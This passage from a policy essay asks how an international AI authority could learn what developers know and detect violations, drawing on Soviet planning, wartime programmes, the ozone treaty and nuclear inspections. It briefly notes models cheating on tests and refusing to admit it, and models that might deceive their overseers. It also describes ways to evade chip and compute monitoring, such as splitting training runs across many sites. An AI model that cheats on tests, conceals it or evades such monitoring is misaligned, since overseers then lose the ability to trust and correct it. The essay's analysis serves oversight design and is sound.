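The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill that Kwon and Casper studied, shows how a regulator can lack the information it needs to use its powers. The bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from any developer it covered. But coverage depends on facts such as how much computation a developer has used, and the department could not compel a developer to reveal those facts until it knew that the bill covered that developer. Kwon and Casper write that a company could break the rules for years without the department finding out, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

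The other three laws require developers to disclose more without being asked, though still not much about any particular internal model. The table shows the legal position in January 2026.

| Law or bill | What the regulator learns about internal models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general description of the company's safety process, and reports of serious incidents | A detailed report on each model, which is due only when the company puts it on the market |
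| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of risk, and incident reports within 15 days | The underlying data, and a register of developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly summaries of risk, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers | The underlying data, and a list of each developer's internal models |
| Federal bill | Code, data and weights on request | A way to know whom to ask |

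The two state laws also apply to models that a company uses "extensively" inside its own business, but they don't define that word. A model that engineers retrain every day may change a lot between quarterly reports, and the company mostly decides which changes are big enough to mention.

An international authority could identify the leading developers fairly easily, because they are famous and anyone who buys tens of thousands of specialised chips leaves a trail of invoices and electricity bills. The authority could require everyone using more than a certain amount of computation to register their names and list their internal models. A state could evade this requirement by hiding a whole data centre, but a company that registered and left a model off the list would be taking a clear legal risk. Registration would not enable the authority to understand the listed models, and summaries that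 nobody can verify would help little.

### Audits, penalties and people on the inside

The simplest way to deter false reports is to audit some of the reports. In the earlier example, a developer gains 4 by falsely reporting a cost of 6. If the authority audits one report in five and an audit exposes a lie half the time, the developer has a 10% chance of getting caught, so the fine has to exceed 40 to deter it. The authority can make a smaller fine sufficient by choosing which reports to audit. Nobody gains by claiming a cost of 2 when the true cost is 6, so it can skip reports of 2 and audit every report of 6. The chance of exposure rises to 50%, and a fine just over 8 is enough. By the same reasoning, an authority short of staff should spend more of their time checking claims that a model is safe than admissions that it is dangerous.

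Auditors can establish whether a company ran a test and what the result was, but they would find it very hard to find out whether its engineers suspected the test was too easy. The authority should therefore ask for raw results and transcripts wherever it can, and use the company's own assessment as a guide to what to check.

If a developer faces a heavy penalty whenever it reports a dangerous fault, it will do better not to look for faults, and auditors will then have nothing to find. An authority can reduce this risk by making certain tests compulsory and by punishing concealment much more severely than the fault itself. A developer that found an eleven-month gap in its own filters and reported it promptly should be punished less than one that never checked. But leniency should have limits, because a company that expected forgiveness for every fault it reported would have less reason to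 prevent them.

Employees know things that no document contains, and they can speak when their employer won't. California's law requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for safety concerns, and protects the staff responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents. Kwon and Casper point out that whistleblowing still depends on an insider recognising the problem, understanding why a regulator would care, and risking a career. It also works better in organisations where many people see the work. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people may see any one part of it. The agents themselves seem unlikely to report problems, since some models wouldn't admit to cheating on the British tests.

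The draft SAFE AI Act, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would place government evaluators inside American AI companies. Federal inspectors already work at American nuclear plants, where they can see monitoring data as it comes in. An on-site evaluator sees ordinary work as well as accidents, and soon learns which documents exist, which makes a power to demand documents far more useful. The November assessment of Anthropic suggests that even a temporary team can learn a lot. A government team could have the legal right to see everything, and the company would have no veto over what the team told the authority.

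Such a scheme wouldn't have to be large. Keeping two and a half people at each of ten companies all year would take 25 evaluators. But METR's team studied only one question, and an authority would have many to study. The authority would also need evaluators good enough to notice what a company's own engineers had missed, and the companies would be trying to hire the same people.

Evaluators who spend years in one company's offices may come to share its view of which risks matter. The authority could rotate them among companies, and those who had worked at several could make the comparisons that Shleifer's scheme relies on. But they would also arrive at each company knowing its rivals' secrets, so companies would have a reason to show them as little as the law allowed.

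## What the record of central planning shows

The Soviet Union is the largest case of central direction and one of the least encouraging. Its factories had good reason to hide what they knew from the authority above them. Since the archives opened in the early 1990s, economic historians have been able to compare what planners believed with what factories did. Central direction worked better in wartime America and under the treaty on the ozone layer, partly because the central authority needed to know much less.

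### How Gosplan balanced materials

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning commission, drew up a balance for each important good. As Susan Linz explains in *Material Balances*, supply had to equal demand on paper:

output + stocks + imports = industry's needs + households' needs + exports

Gosplan first sent each factory a provisional output target. The factory replied with a list of the materials it would need, and Gosplan adjusted quantities until supplies matched requirements. If factories wanted 12 million tonnes of steel and only 10 million were available, Gosplan gave less to low-priority users, typically those supplying consumers, instead of raising the price as Lange's imaginary board would have done. Less steel might mean fewer lorries, which upset the balance for other goods, so the planners had to adjust quantities again.

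To plan well, central planners needed to know what every factory could make and what materials it would use, so they asked the factories. Staff could earn bonuses of up to 60% of their monthly wage for meeting targets. Managers expected those targets to be high, so they ordered too much material and understated their capacity.

The planners knew that factories padded their supply requests but couldn't tell how much any one request was padded. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, a survey of the archival research, quote a minister who asked how his factories had met their targets in full with half the supplies they had requested. An official who looked back over two years of reports found output at 102 or 103% of plan each time, with supplies at only 40% of requests. Without reliable figures, supply officials relied on intuition. One described giving 100 units to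 one branch and 90 to another, then reversing the amounts the next quarter to see what happened.

In the early 1930s, Gosplan's most comprehensive balances covered 42 materials, fuels and types of machinery. By 1973 it was balancing 1,943 items, according to the P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning in the Central Planning System of the Soviet Union*. Ministries handled the details and bargained over everything, including each year's procedure for making the plan. Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, call planning "a process of information exchange and negotiation". Searches of the ministries' archives have found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939.

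Subordinates passed even small decisions upwards because any superior could overrule them. Stalin spent 1,700 hours in official meetings in 1934. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed the price of vegetables in Moscow, while producers largely decided for themselves how to spend their investment budgets. An AI authority with the final say over every model could end up in the same position, since a developer that asks permission for everything can't be blamed later.

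### The ratchet

Planners didn't know what a factory could produce, so they usually set its target by adding a little to last year's output. Harrison (2006), in *Five-Year Plan*, explains that this made targets feasible and slightly demanding. But it also punished success. In a simple example, a factory can make 120 units a year and has a target of 100. The manager earns 1,000 roubles for meeting the target, plus 20 for each unit above it, and nothing for missing it. Next year's target will be this year's output plus 5%.

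| | Year 1 output | Year 1 bonus | Year 2 target | Year 2 output | Year 2 bonus | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort in both years | 120 | 1,400 | 126 | 120 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Holding back in year 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 105 | 120 | 1,300 | 2,300 |

The manager earns 900 roubles more by making 20 fewer units. If there were a third year, the manager would also gain by holding back in the second, and the planners might never find out that the factory could make 120. This is called the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980) analysed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* as a trade-off between better rewards now and harder targets later.

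A safety regulator could easily create a ratchet. Suppose it required each developer's models to cheat less often than they had the year before. By Gray Swan's figures, OpenAI would then face a much stricter limit than Google, because OpenAI's best model already cheats far less. A developer with a new safeguard might also hold it back until a year when it needed an improvement. The authority could avoid this by setting one limit for everyone, or by basing each developer's limit on its competitors' results.

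*The Ratchet Effect*, a study of surveys from 2011 to 2019, found strong evidence that firms raise managers' targets after good results, but rejected the hypothesis that this weakens the managers' incentives. Soviet reformers had less success in keeping the ratchet from weakening incentives. In the 1960s and 1970s they tried to reward factories for revealing their true capacity. That required prices that reflected what goods were worth, and setting those prices required information the factories held. The factories withheld it because they expected planners to use it to make them work harder.

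### What the reports were worth

Stalin saw that people judged by results would lie about them. *Gosplan* (Harrison, 2004) describes how he excused Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, from responsibility for the economy's performance and punished its officials only when they took sides. An AI authority could sensibly copy this by never judging its evaluators on how many models they approve. But Gosplan still got most of its information from the producers. Ministries withheld figures from it, citing national security, and arms factories told the defence ministry that their costs were too secret to share with it.

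*Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) provides the best evidence on outright false reports. It covers 59 trials from 1946–47 and 88 cases that party investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962. Earlier scholars, relying on emigrants and the Soviet press, had believed that small lies were common and large ones rare. Where Harrison could measure the lie, it averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party investigations. These figures probably exaggerate the typical lie, since officials probably picked out serious cases. Nobody knows how many other cases went unrecorded.

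Collusion was normal because a factory that had delivered less than it claimed needed its customer, and often its local party bosses, to keep quiet. One party investigation found that 76 officials had known about a fraud. In August 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its monthly target, but it did not reach the target until 15 September. The regional party found out and encouraged the factory to catch up quietly. Workers began to grumble when the factory won a prize for its performance, and their complaints probably exposed the scheme.

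The largest scandal followed Nikita Khrushchev's December 1958 campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. Deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million. The party chief of Riazan province made spectacular promises, and other regions copied him. To appear to keep these promises, officials counted the same meat several times as it moved between provinces. The party's control commission later admitted that it had received warnings but had not put them together. The deception failed in January 1961 because the meat never reached consumers.

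### Computers to the rescue

Lange thought that computers had settled his old argument with Hayek. In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, he proposed to put the economy's equations into a computer and have the answer "in less than a second". He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, slow and prone to swings. But he accepted that some economic problems were too complex for any computer, and that the market would have to confirm the computer's forecasts for consumer goods. He didn't discuss where the numbers in the equations would come from, which in the Soviet Union would have been the managers who were ordering too much steel.

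In 1962, the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network for managing the economy, later known as OGAS. *A Internyet comunista* (Santos Junior, 2024) reports that officials debated it until 1970 and partially rejected it. The Cosmos Institute blames the project's cost, while the historian Benjamin Peters, who worked from archives, puts more weight on competition among self-interested institutions. Ministries went on to build their own computer systems, which gave each ministry better information but gave the centre little more. OGAS therefore failed before anyone could test whether it would work, partly because the people who held the information did not want to share it.

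Chile got further. In 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government, which was nationalising industry faster than it could manage it, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes a design that required much less information than Gosplan did. Each factory would report a handful of figures, such as its energy use and the share of workers absent. Software would look for unusual changes and alert the factory's manager first, then higher officials only if the manager had not fixed the problem within a set time.

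The system never worked like that. Factories reported once a day at most and often had to be reminded. The project could use only one mainframe computer, and after delays of more than 48 hours the team moved to a less busy one. Medina's later article in Spanish adds that results went straight to the development agency's control room, bypassing the factory managers whose independence the design was meant to protect. The operations room, with its seven chairs and wall screens, was only ever a prototype.

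The telex machines were more useful than the computer. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where fuel was short. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. The network helped the government survive the strike, but could do nothing about inflation, the shortage of foreign credit or the military coup that ended the project in September 1973. Cybersyn is therefore weak evidence about computerised planning, though its alerts are a good model for an authority with few staff.

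### Two wartime successes

An atomic bomb requires either uranium-235 or plutonium, and when the Manhattan Project began in 1942, nobody knew which way of making them would work on an industrial scale. Hewlett and Anderson's official history, *The New World* (1962), recounts how the scientists in charge compared three ways of separating uranium and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. They could not rank the five, so they recommended pursuing them all.

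The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge, one of its methods for enriching uranium, within months. In 1944, when the gaseous diffusion plant was behind schedule, the project added thermal diffusion, which the Navy had been developing separately. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb eventually passed through plants of different kinds, each enriching it further. The project also changed its plans for the plutonium bomb after measurements in 1944 showed that plutonium made in a reactor would go off too early in the planned gun-type design. Los Alamos quickly reorganised around another design, which a small group was already studying. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, after spending about $2 billion.

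This is the best historical support for a joint project, because it shows that one authority can fund rival approaches and change course. But the Navy's method came from outside, and the project paid it little attention until the project itself was in difficulty. Similarly, Gregory and Harrison find that Soviet planners did best in defence and atomic technology, where the decisive information about what to fund came from watching progress abroad. A worldwide AI project would have no foreign projects to learn from in this way.

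In 1942 the War Production Board, which oversaw American war production, gave urgent orders priority ratings, but officials issued so many high ratings that they soon did little to distinguish the urgent orders. The Controlled Materials Plan, in full operation from July 1943, rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. The Army, the Navy and a few other agencies told the Board how much of each metal they needed. The Board cut the requests to fit the supply, and the agencies divided their shares among contractors, who passed some on to their suppliers. Nearly every weapon needed at least one of the three metals, so the Board could steer the whole programme by allocating them, without knowing how the weapons were built.

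The centre also knew, as no company did, that the economy could not deliver everything the military planned for 1943. Economists at the Board, including Simon Kuznets, worked this out by adding up the plans, and the military cut its programme from about $93 billion to about $80 billion. American factories built some 96,000 aircraft in 1944, twice as many as in 1942. But Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that productivity in manufacturing fell substantially as firms struggled with shortages and unfamiliar products.

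Advanced chips are the obvious equivalent of steel for an AI authority. The authority could ration them without knowing much about what developers do with them, which is a strength if the aim is to slow everyone down, but rationing would not direct the chips towards safer work.

### How far AI safety resembles these cases

Both wartime programmes had a clear goal, few outputs and quick feedback on whether they were succeeding. They also had money and public support that a peacetime authority could not count on.

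| | Goal | What the centre had to decide | How failure came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A working bomb | Which of a few methods to fund | Measurements within weeks or months, then a test |
| Controlled Materials Plan | More weapons | Who got three metals | Missed deliveries |
| Soviet civilian economy | Growth, and much else | Supplies of thousands of goods | Shortages, often after false reports |
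| Frontier AI safety | No catastrophe, at a tolerable cost | Which models and safeguards to allow | Quickly for common faults, perhaps too late for the worst |

Some tasks in AI safety are much like the wartime ones. Protecting weights from theft has a clear goal, and hired attackers can show within weeks whether the defences hold. An authority could run that work centrally with some confidence. Judging whether a new model would deceive its overseers is much less like building a bomb, because no agreed test settles the matter. The authority would need to watch only a handful of developers, but their models can fail in an unlimited number of ways.

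The Manhattan Project could not safely test whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, a possibility Edward Teller raised in 1942. His colleagues calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, and they went ahead. They could do this because their theory of nuclear reactions was reliable enough to apply to something nobody had tried. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a more capable model will behave.

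Secrecy made the Manhattan Project less safe. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction, because the Army had not told them what it was for. Los Alamos had to persuade the Army to let Feynman explain the danger to them. A joint AI project that told each member of staff only some of its secrets would run a similar risk.

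### An international body that industry talked to

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, is the best precedent for an international body that learned what companies knew. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, foams and the cleaning of circuit boards. The treaty's members first agreed to halve their use of these chemicals by the late 1990s and to review the limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. To tighten the limits, governments needed to know how fast each industry could switch to something else, and the companies knew this far better than governments did.

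The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration or solvents. Engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals sat on these committees with officials and academics. Members served as individuals, and governments kept the power to decide. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson credits the panel's technical assessments with much of the treaty's success.

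Companies took part because they gained from it. The treaty already required cuts, so every user needed alternatives and could learn about them from the other engineers on the committee. Makers of substitutes wanted customers. Electronics firms such as AT&T and Northern Telecom shared methods of cleaning circuit boards without CFCs because they competed over telephone equipment, not solvents. It was also hard for a member to claim that a switch was impossible when another member's company had already switched.

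Governments quickly changed the controls in response to the findings. In 1989 the experts reported that industry could almost eliminate the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by then. After a further assessment in 1991 showed that faster progress was possible, governments moved developed countries' deadline up to 1996. They didn't have to renegotiate the treaty, because a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, either superpower could block a stricter compute threshold.

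The panel was less successful where companies had no good alternative. Developed countries were supposed to stop most uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, but American growers obtained exemptions for about another decade. The committee judging such requests relied heavily on what the applicants told it. The experts also concentrated on replacing CFCs, and some of the replacements were HFCs, which damage the climate.

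An AI panel built this way would ask developers' engineers which safeguards are practical and how soon everyone could adopt them. In the earlier case, companies had a reason to talk because governments had already set a binding limit. The UN's scientific panel on AI has no such limit behind it, so developers have less to gain from telling it what they know. They may also be more guarded than the electronics firms were, because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more competitive.

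### Preventing instead of producing

In some ways, an AI authority would face an easier problem than Soviet planners did. Soviet managers lied under a dictatorship that imprisoned people for failure, and the planners tried to run a whole economy. An AI authority could test models itself and would have far fewer decisions to make.

In another way, the record of central planning understates the problem. Planners wanted output, and missing output is eventually noticed. A safety authority mainly wants to prevent rare events, and their absence is weak evidence that it is succeeding, as is also true of competing private regulators. A false report about safety could therefore go undetected for much longer than a false report about meat production.

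The Chernobyl disaster is a closer parallel to what an AI authority would face. In 1983, tests at a reactor in Lithuania revealed that inserting the control rods to shut it down could briefly increase its power. *INSAG-7* (1992), a report by the IAEA's safety advisers, says the chief designer told other plants with the same type of reactor that restrictions on the rods would follow. Nobody imposed them. Three years later, operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button with almost all the rods withdrawn, and the reactor exploded. The central authorities had the knowledge they needed and had passed some of it on, but nothing had yet gone wrong to make anyone act on it.

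## Does concentration make violations easier to detect?

Defenders of a single authority can argue that it would have few people and places to follow, and so could know more about each. A handful of firms make the chips, and the largest training runs fill buildings that are hard to hide. Belfield thinks that by 2030 one run could draw 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people. If only a joint project may train frontier models, any other run of that size is suspect whatever its purpose, as a private uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan.

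Part of this advantage exists whatever form the authority takes. Chip-making is already concentrated, and a licensing authority or a halt would benefit from that as much as a joint project would. Closing every developer but one would help less than it seems, because inspectors would still have to check the data centres that run existing models.

### Finding the chips

Tracking would begin at the factory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the AI chips that American firms design. Belfield proposes recording each chip in a registry under a unique number. Owners would report every transfer, and auditors would visit randomly chosen chips to check that they were at their registered locations.

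Random visits can reveal a lot for little work. Suppose the registry lists 5 million chips and someone has secretly moved 5,000 of them, enough to train a model like GPT-4 in about three months. One chip in a thousand is then missing, and an auditor who looks for n chips discovers at least one gap with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 chips. Some gaps would be innocent, so owners would have to hand in broken chips instead of throwing them away.

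However, an audit of the registry can't find a chip that never entered it. Millions of chips left the factory before any registry existed, and China makes some of its own on older machines. Smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to a 2025 estimate by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Even 10,000 H100s could train two models the size of GPT-4 in 100 days.

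Scher and colleagues would combine electricity data, public information, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowing to find unregistered chips. A power company's records might show a warehouse using far more electricity than its declared business needs. Satellite photographs could then reveal a data centre's cooling equipment, and intelligence services could find out who had bought the servers. If the owner had no good explanation, the authority would demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site. A whistleblower, such as an electrician or engineer, could make most of these steps unnecessary.

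How well such a search works depends on the size of the run. The table assumes H100s running at half their top speed for 100 days, each using 1.4 kilowatts including servers and cooling.

| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's proposed ban begins | 230 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as for GPT-4 | 4,600 | 6.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, Forethought's limit outside a joint project | 230,000 | 320 megawatts |

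Electricity records would almost certainly expose the largest of these runs, but the smallest uses only about as much power as a big supermarket. A halt with a low limit therefore requires the most searching, even though it requires the least understanding of AI, and the search gets harder as better algorithms force the limit down. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume that developers will also learn to split a run among many sites with little loss. The 230,000 chips could then be spread across a thousand buildings, each as inconspicuous as the supermarket.

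### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are computing. Testing a company's public products wouldn't tell them, because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, a state could keep another model for its own cyberattacks. The paper describes more than twenty checking methods, many of which don't exist yet, and arranges them in six layers so that a cheat who defeats one layer still has to get past the others.

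| Method | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, electricity data, satellite images | Where large groups of chips probably are | Available now |
| Registry with random audits | Whether declared chips are in place | Needs an agreement more than new technology |
| Confidential computing | Which program a chip ran, without revealing the data | Built into some leading chips |
| Sensors on chips | How much computation the chips did | Research |
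| Recorders in network equipment | What data passed between groups of chips | Research, perhaps months of focused work |
| New features inside chips | Location or type of use | Several years away |

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, says inspectors should be able to establish, now or soon, how much computation a developer uses, where it takes place, and how much of it goes into training. Harack and colleagues examine the harder question of whether rival states could verify detailed rules about the computation itself while keeping their secrets. They conclude that states couldn't do so in 2025 but probably could after five years of serious effort.

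Their main scheme relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters calculated from pieces of data. A commitment doesn't reveal the data, but if anyone later alters the data, the string no longer matches.

1. While a developer trains a model, trusted equipment in its data centre produces commitments for the code, the data and the resulting weights, and sends them to the inspectors.
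2. The developer keeps the originals secret.
3. Later, it sends encrypted copies to a neutral data centre, which both sides have inspected and which neither controls.
4. Software there confirms that the copies match the commitments, then runs the inspectors' own secret tests on them.
5. Both sides learn the result, and the neutral data centre deletes the copies.

The scheme prevents the developer from substituting a harmless model for the real one and the inspectors from taking the real one. Parts of this already work. *AI Verification* (Harack et al., 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, have demonstrated checks that protect both sides' secrets. Such checks would be much harder between hostile states than between willing partners. Harack and colleagues knew of no civilian AI data centre that could withstand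 a serious attack by a capable state's hackers, and a neutral one would be a very attractive target. They also doubt that the scheme can cover AI systems that use the internet while they work, as agents do, because the recorders can't monitor the outside world.

All this assumes that governments want verification to work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly makes the same assumption. The nuclear inspectors had to deal with governments that did not want verification to work.

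### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. In the 1980s, inspectors came about twice a year to Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, to count the reactor fuel, and each time it was all there. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, and at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq was building a full-size enrichment plant.

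After Iraq lost the 1991 war, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, inspectors followed and photographed a convoy of lorries carrying huge pieces of equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The pieces came from calutrons, which separate uranium with electromagnets. Oak Ridge had used them in the 1940s, and Western experts considered them so wasteful that hardly anyone had thought to look for them. Inspectors had missed an old method, whereas the atomic consultants of 1946 had worried about inspectors failing to recognise a new one.

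The inspectors had done the job that the rules gave them. Iraq had to declare its nuclear material, and the IAEA checked that whatever Iraq declared was still in place. It made little attempt to find out whether the declaration was complete. It had the power to ask for special inspections elsewhere, but it had never used this power on an undeclared site and had almost no information of its own about where to look. Nor did the visits fully secure the declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to turn that fuel into a single bomb before inspectors could raise the alarm.

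The IAEA's inspections in Iraq were like an audit of a chip registry that finds every listed chip. Iraq's programme employed thousands of people at a few large sites, and its enrichment plant needed an enormous supply of electricity. This concentration didn't help much with detection, because a large site is a warning only to someone who knows, or can go and find out, what is inside.

### What changed afterwards

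In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that widens what states must declare and where inspectors may go. A state that accepts it must report nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of important equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. The IAEA also began to regularly use satellite images and intelligence from governments. But states can decline to sign, and about 140 have a protocol in force.

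Iran was the most important test of the new methods. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then asked to see a workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed them for months while it renovated the building, but their swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium. Many of the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan. Even so, Iran soon admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop.

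Such evidence exposed a violation in North Korea but did not stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992 the IAEA found from samples that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) calls the IAEA "extraordinarily successful" at safeguarding, with the exception of Iraq. That is a fair description of its work at declared sites but a generous one of its record on hidden sites. Iranian exiles exposed the Natanz enrichment site, and the IAEA learned of a reactor in Syria only after Israel had bombed it in 2007. Its inspectors have been very good at confirming or refuting suspicions, but those suspicions have usually come from others. An AI authority would need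 the same outside help, plus a right to enter undeclared sites.

### Chips, software and uranium

Afina and Lewis think that IAEA-style inspection would fail for AI because nuclear material gives off measurable signals and software doesn't. They are right about software, since copying a model onto a disk leaves no physical trace for an inspector to detect. But training a frontier model requires a great many chips, which are physical objects like uranium and come from fewer suppliers. Their objection is therefore much stronger against controlling existing models than against controlling the training of new ones.

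Chips are hard to police even though they are physical objects. A plant that has enriched uranium stays contaminated for years, but a data centre looks the same after a forbidden training run as after a month of answering customers' questions, so an inspector who arrives late has to rely on records. Chips also have many lawful uses, and the most powerful gaming cards are nearly as good for AI as specialised ones. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and has been able to plan its inspections around that figure for decades. There is no such stable figure for chips, because every improvement in algorithms lowers the number needed to train a model of a given capability.

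AI inspectors have two advantages over nuclear inspectors. Hidden chips fall behind newer ones and start to fail within a few years, while hidden plutonium lasts for thousands of years. Chips, unlike uranium, can also keep a record of what people have done with them, if the commitments that Harack and colleagues describe turn out to be secure.

### A lawful run can still be dangerous

Suppose the whole system works. The authority knows where every important chip is, and the neutral data centre confirms that a developer trained its new model on the declared data, with the declared code, using 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model passed every required test. It could still deceive its users or help someone make a pathogen. Verification establishes who is training what, but the authority can judge whether the resulting model is dangerous only as well as current science allows.

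Harack and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector who sees all the data going in and out of a data centre "won't know its full meaning". Their scheme can apply only rules that somebody has turned into a software test, and a pass is only as reliable as the test. A test for the size of a training run is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one for whether a model would turn on its overseers. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

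This limitation affects a halt least, as long as the halt is only a limit on computation, because enforcers then have to establish only that nobody has exceeded the limit. MIRI's draft also restricts research, and inspectors can't enforce those restrictions without judging which work is dangerous. Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft, acknowledged in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

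Verification would deal with much of a licensing authority's problem with dishonest reports, since a developer could no longer test one model and release another. Even with genuine evidence, the authority would have to decide whether it justified a licence.

A joint project needs verification mainly to check on outsiders. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources easy to verify even today, because members of a shared institution can normally see what it does with their contributions. The ban on rivals is harder to verify because it governs what happens in everyone else's data centres, so it belongs among the measures that need years of preparation. Being able to see what the project does also wouldn't help its leaders decide whether their next model was safe to train. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared a non-proliferation regime, a regime based on verification and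 an international monopoly, and concluded that it was too soon to say which was the most feasible. Verification methods have improved since then, which helps a halt more than it helps the designs that must also judge safety.

### Who inspects the authority?

Concentrating development in a joint project makes violations easier to detect outside the project, but not inside it. Any vast training run outside the project's own data centre would be suspicious. If the project's leaders trained a model there for their own purposes, however, or its engineers misread a worrying result, an inspector who counted chips would see what looked like a lawful run. There would be no rival developer to catch such mistakes, as there could be under a licensing authority, and the secrecy that protected the weights from theft would also hide the project's errors.

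One remedy is for member states to send their own inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Uppsala University (2026) contrasts this with the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, which employs about a hundred international civil servants. National inspectors work for a government that wants to know about violations by the other side. MIRI's draft follows the missile treaty in letting the United States and China each verify compliance independently.

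AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors from rival countries inside AI companies. They would see what the company's head of security sees through its existing monitoring systems, but could not operate anything. The article argues that inspectors watching researchers work could enforce even fine-grained rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, without new technology. The same arrangement could work inside a joint project, but inspectors could leak what they see. The article suggests that these leaks might not be much worse than what rivals already learn, but that argument relies on today's poor security, and a joint project is supposed to be more secure. The fear of spying is also well founded, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the UN's weapons inspections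 in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

Checks by software would reduce that danger because, as Harack notes, all parties can read a program before it runs, which is impossible with a human inspector. A joint project could use the neutral data centre to prove facts about its models to suspicious members without handing over the weights. Harack and colleagues see this as a possible answer to the question of who watches the watchers. A smaller version of the problem remains, because the inspectors' tests are secret and the project would want proof that they contain no spyware. Harack and colleagues suggest developing "meta-evaluations" to check that a secret test does what its owner claims.

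Another approach is to use auditors who belong to neither side. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The sequel, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), maintains that states can constrain development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. An independent audit matters most where the verifier has interests of its own. A joint project that verified its own compliance would have the same conflict of interest as the companies that mark their own tests. An outside auditor could sample its records and repeat the checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose many contributors include staff of METR and the product-safety firm UL Solutions, proposes third-party audits for today's leading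 companies. These would at least create a profession for an international authority to draw on.

Iraq is the best argument for having both international and national inspectors. By 1991 the international inspectors had missed a weapons programme there. In March 2003 the American and British governments insisted that Iraq had revived it, but the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of this and that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were forged. The war began anyway, and the Americans' own survey later confirmed that the IAEA was right.

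Those inspectors could contradict two governments because they had learned their trade elsewhere and knew what a centrifuge programme looked like. Auditors of a joint AI project would find that harder, because once the project was the only place training frontier models, nearly everyone who understood such models would work for it or have learned the job there. Members could pay for a separate team with its own computing power and full access to the project's models, and let it publish its disagreements. They would have to set up the team before closing the other developers, while they could still hire experts independent of the project.
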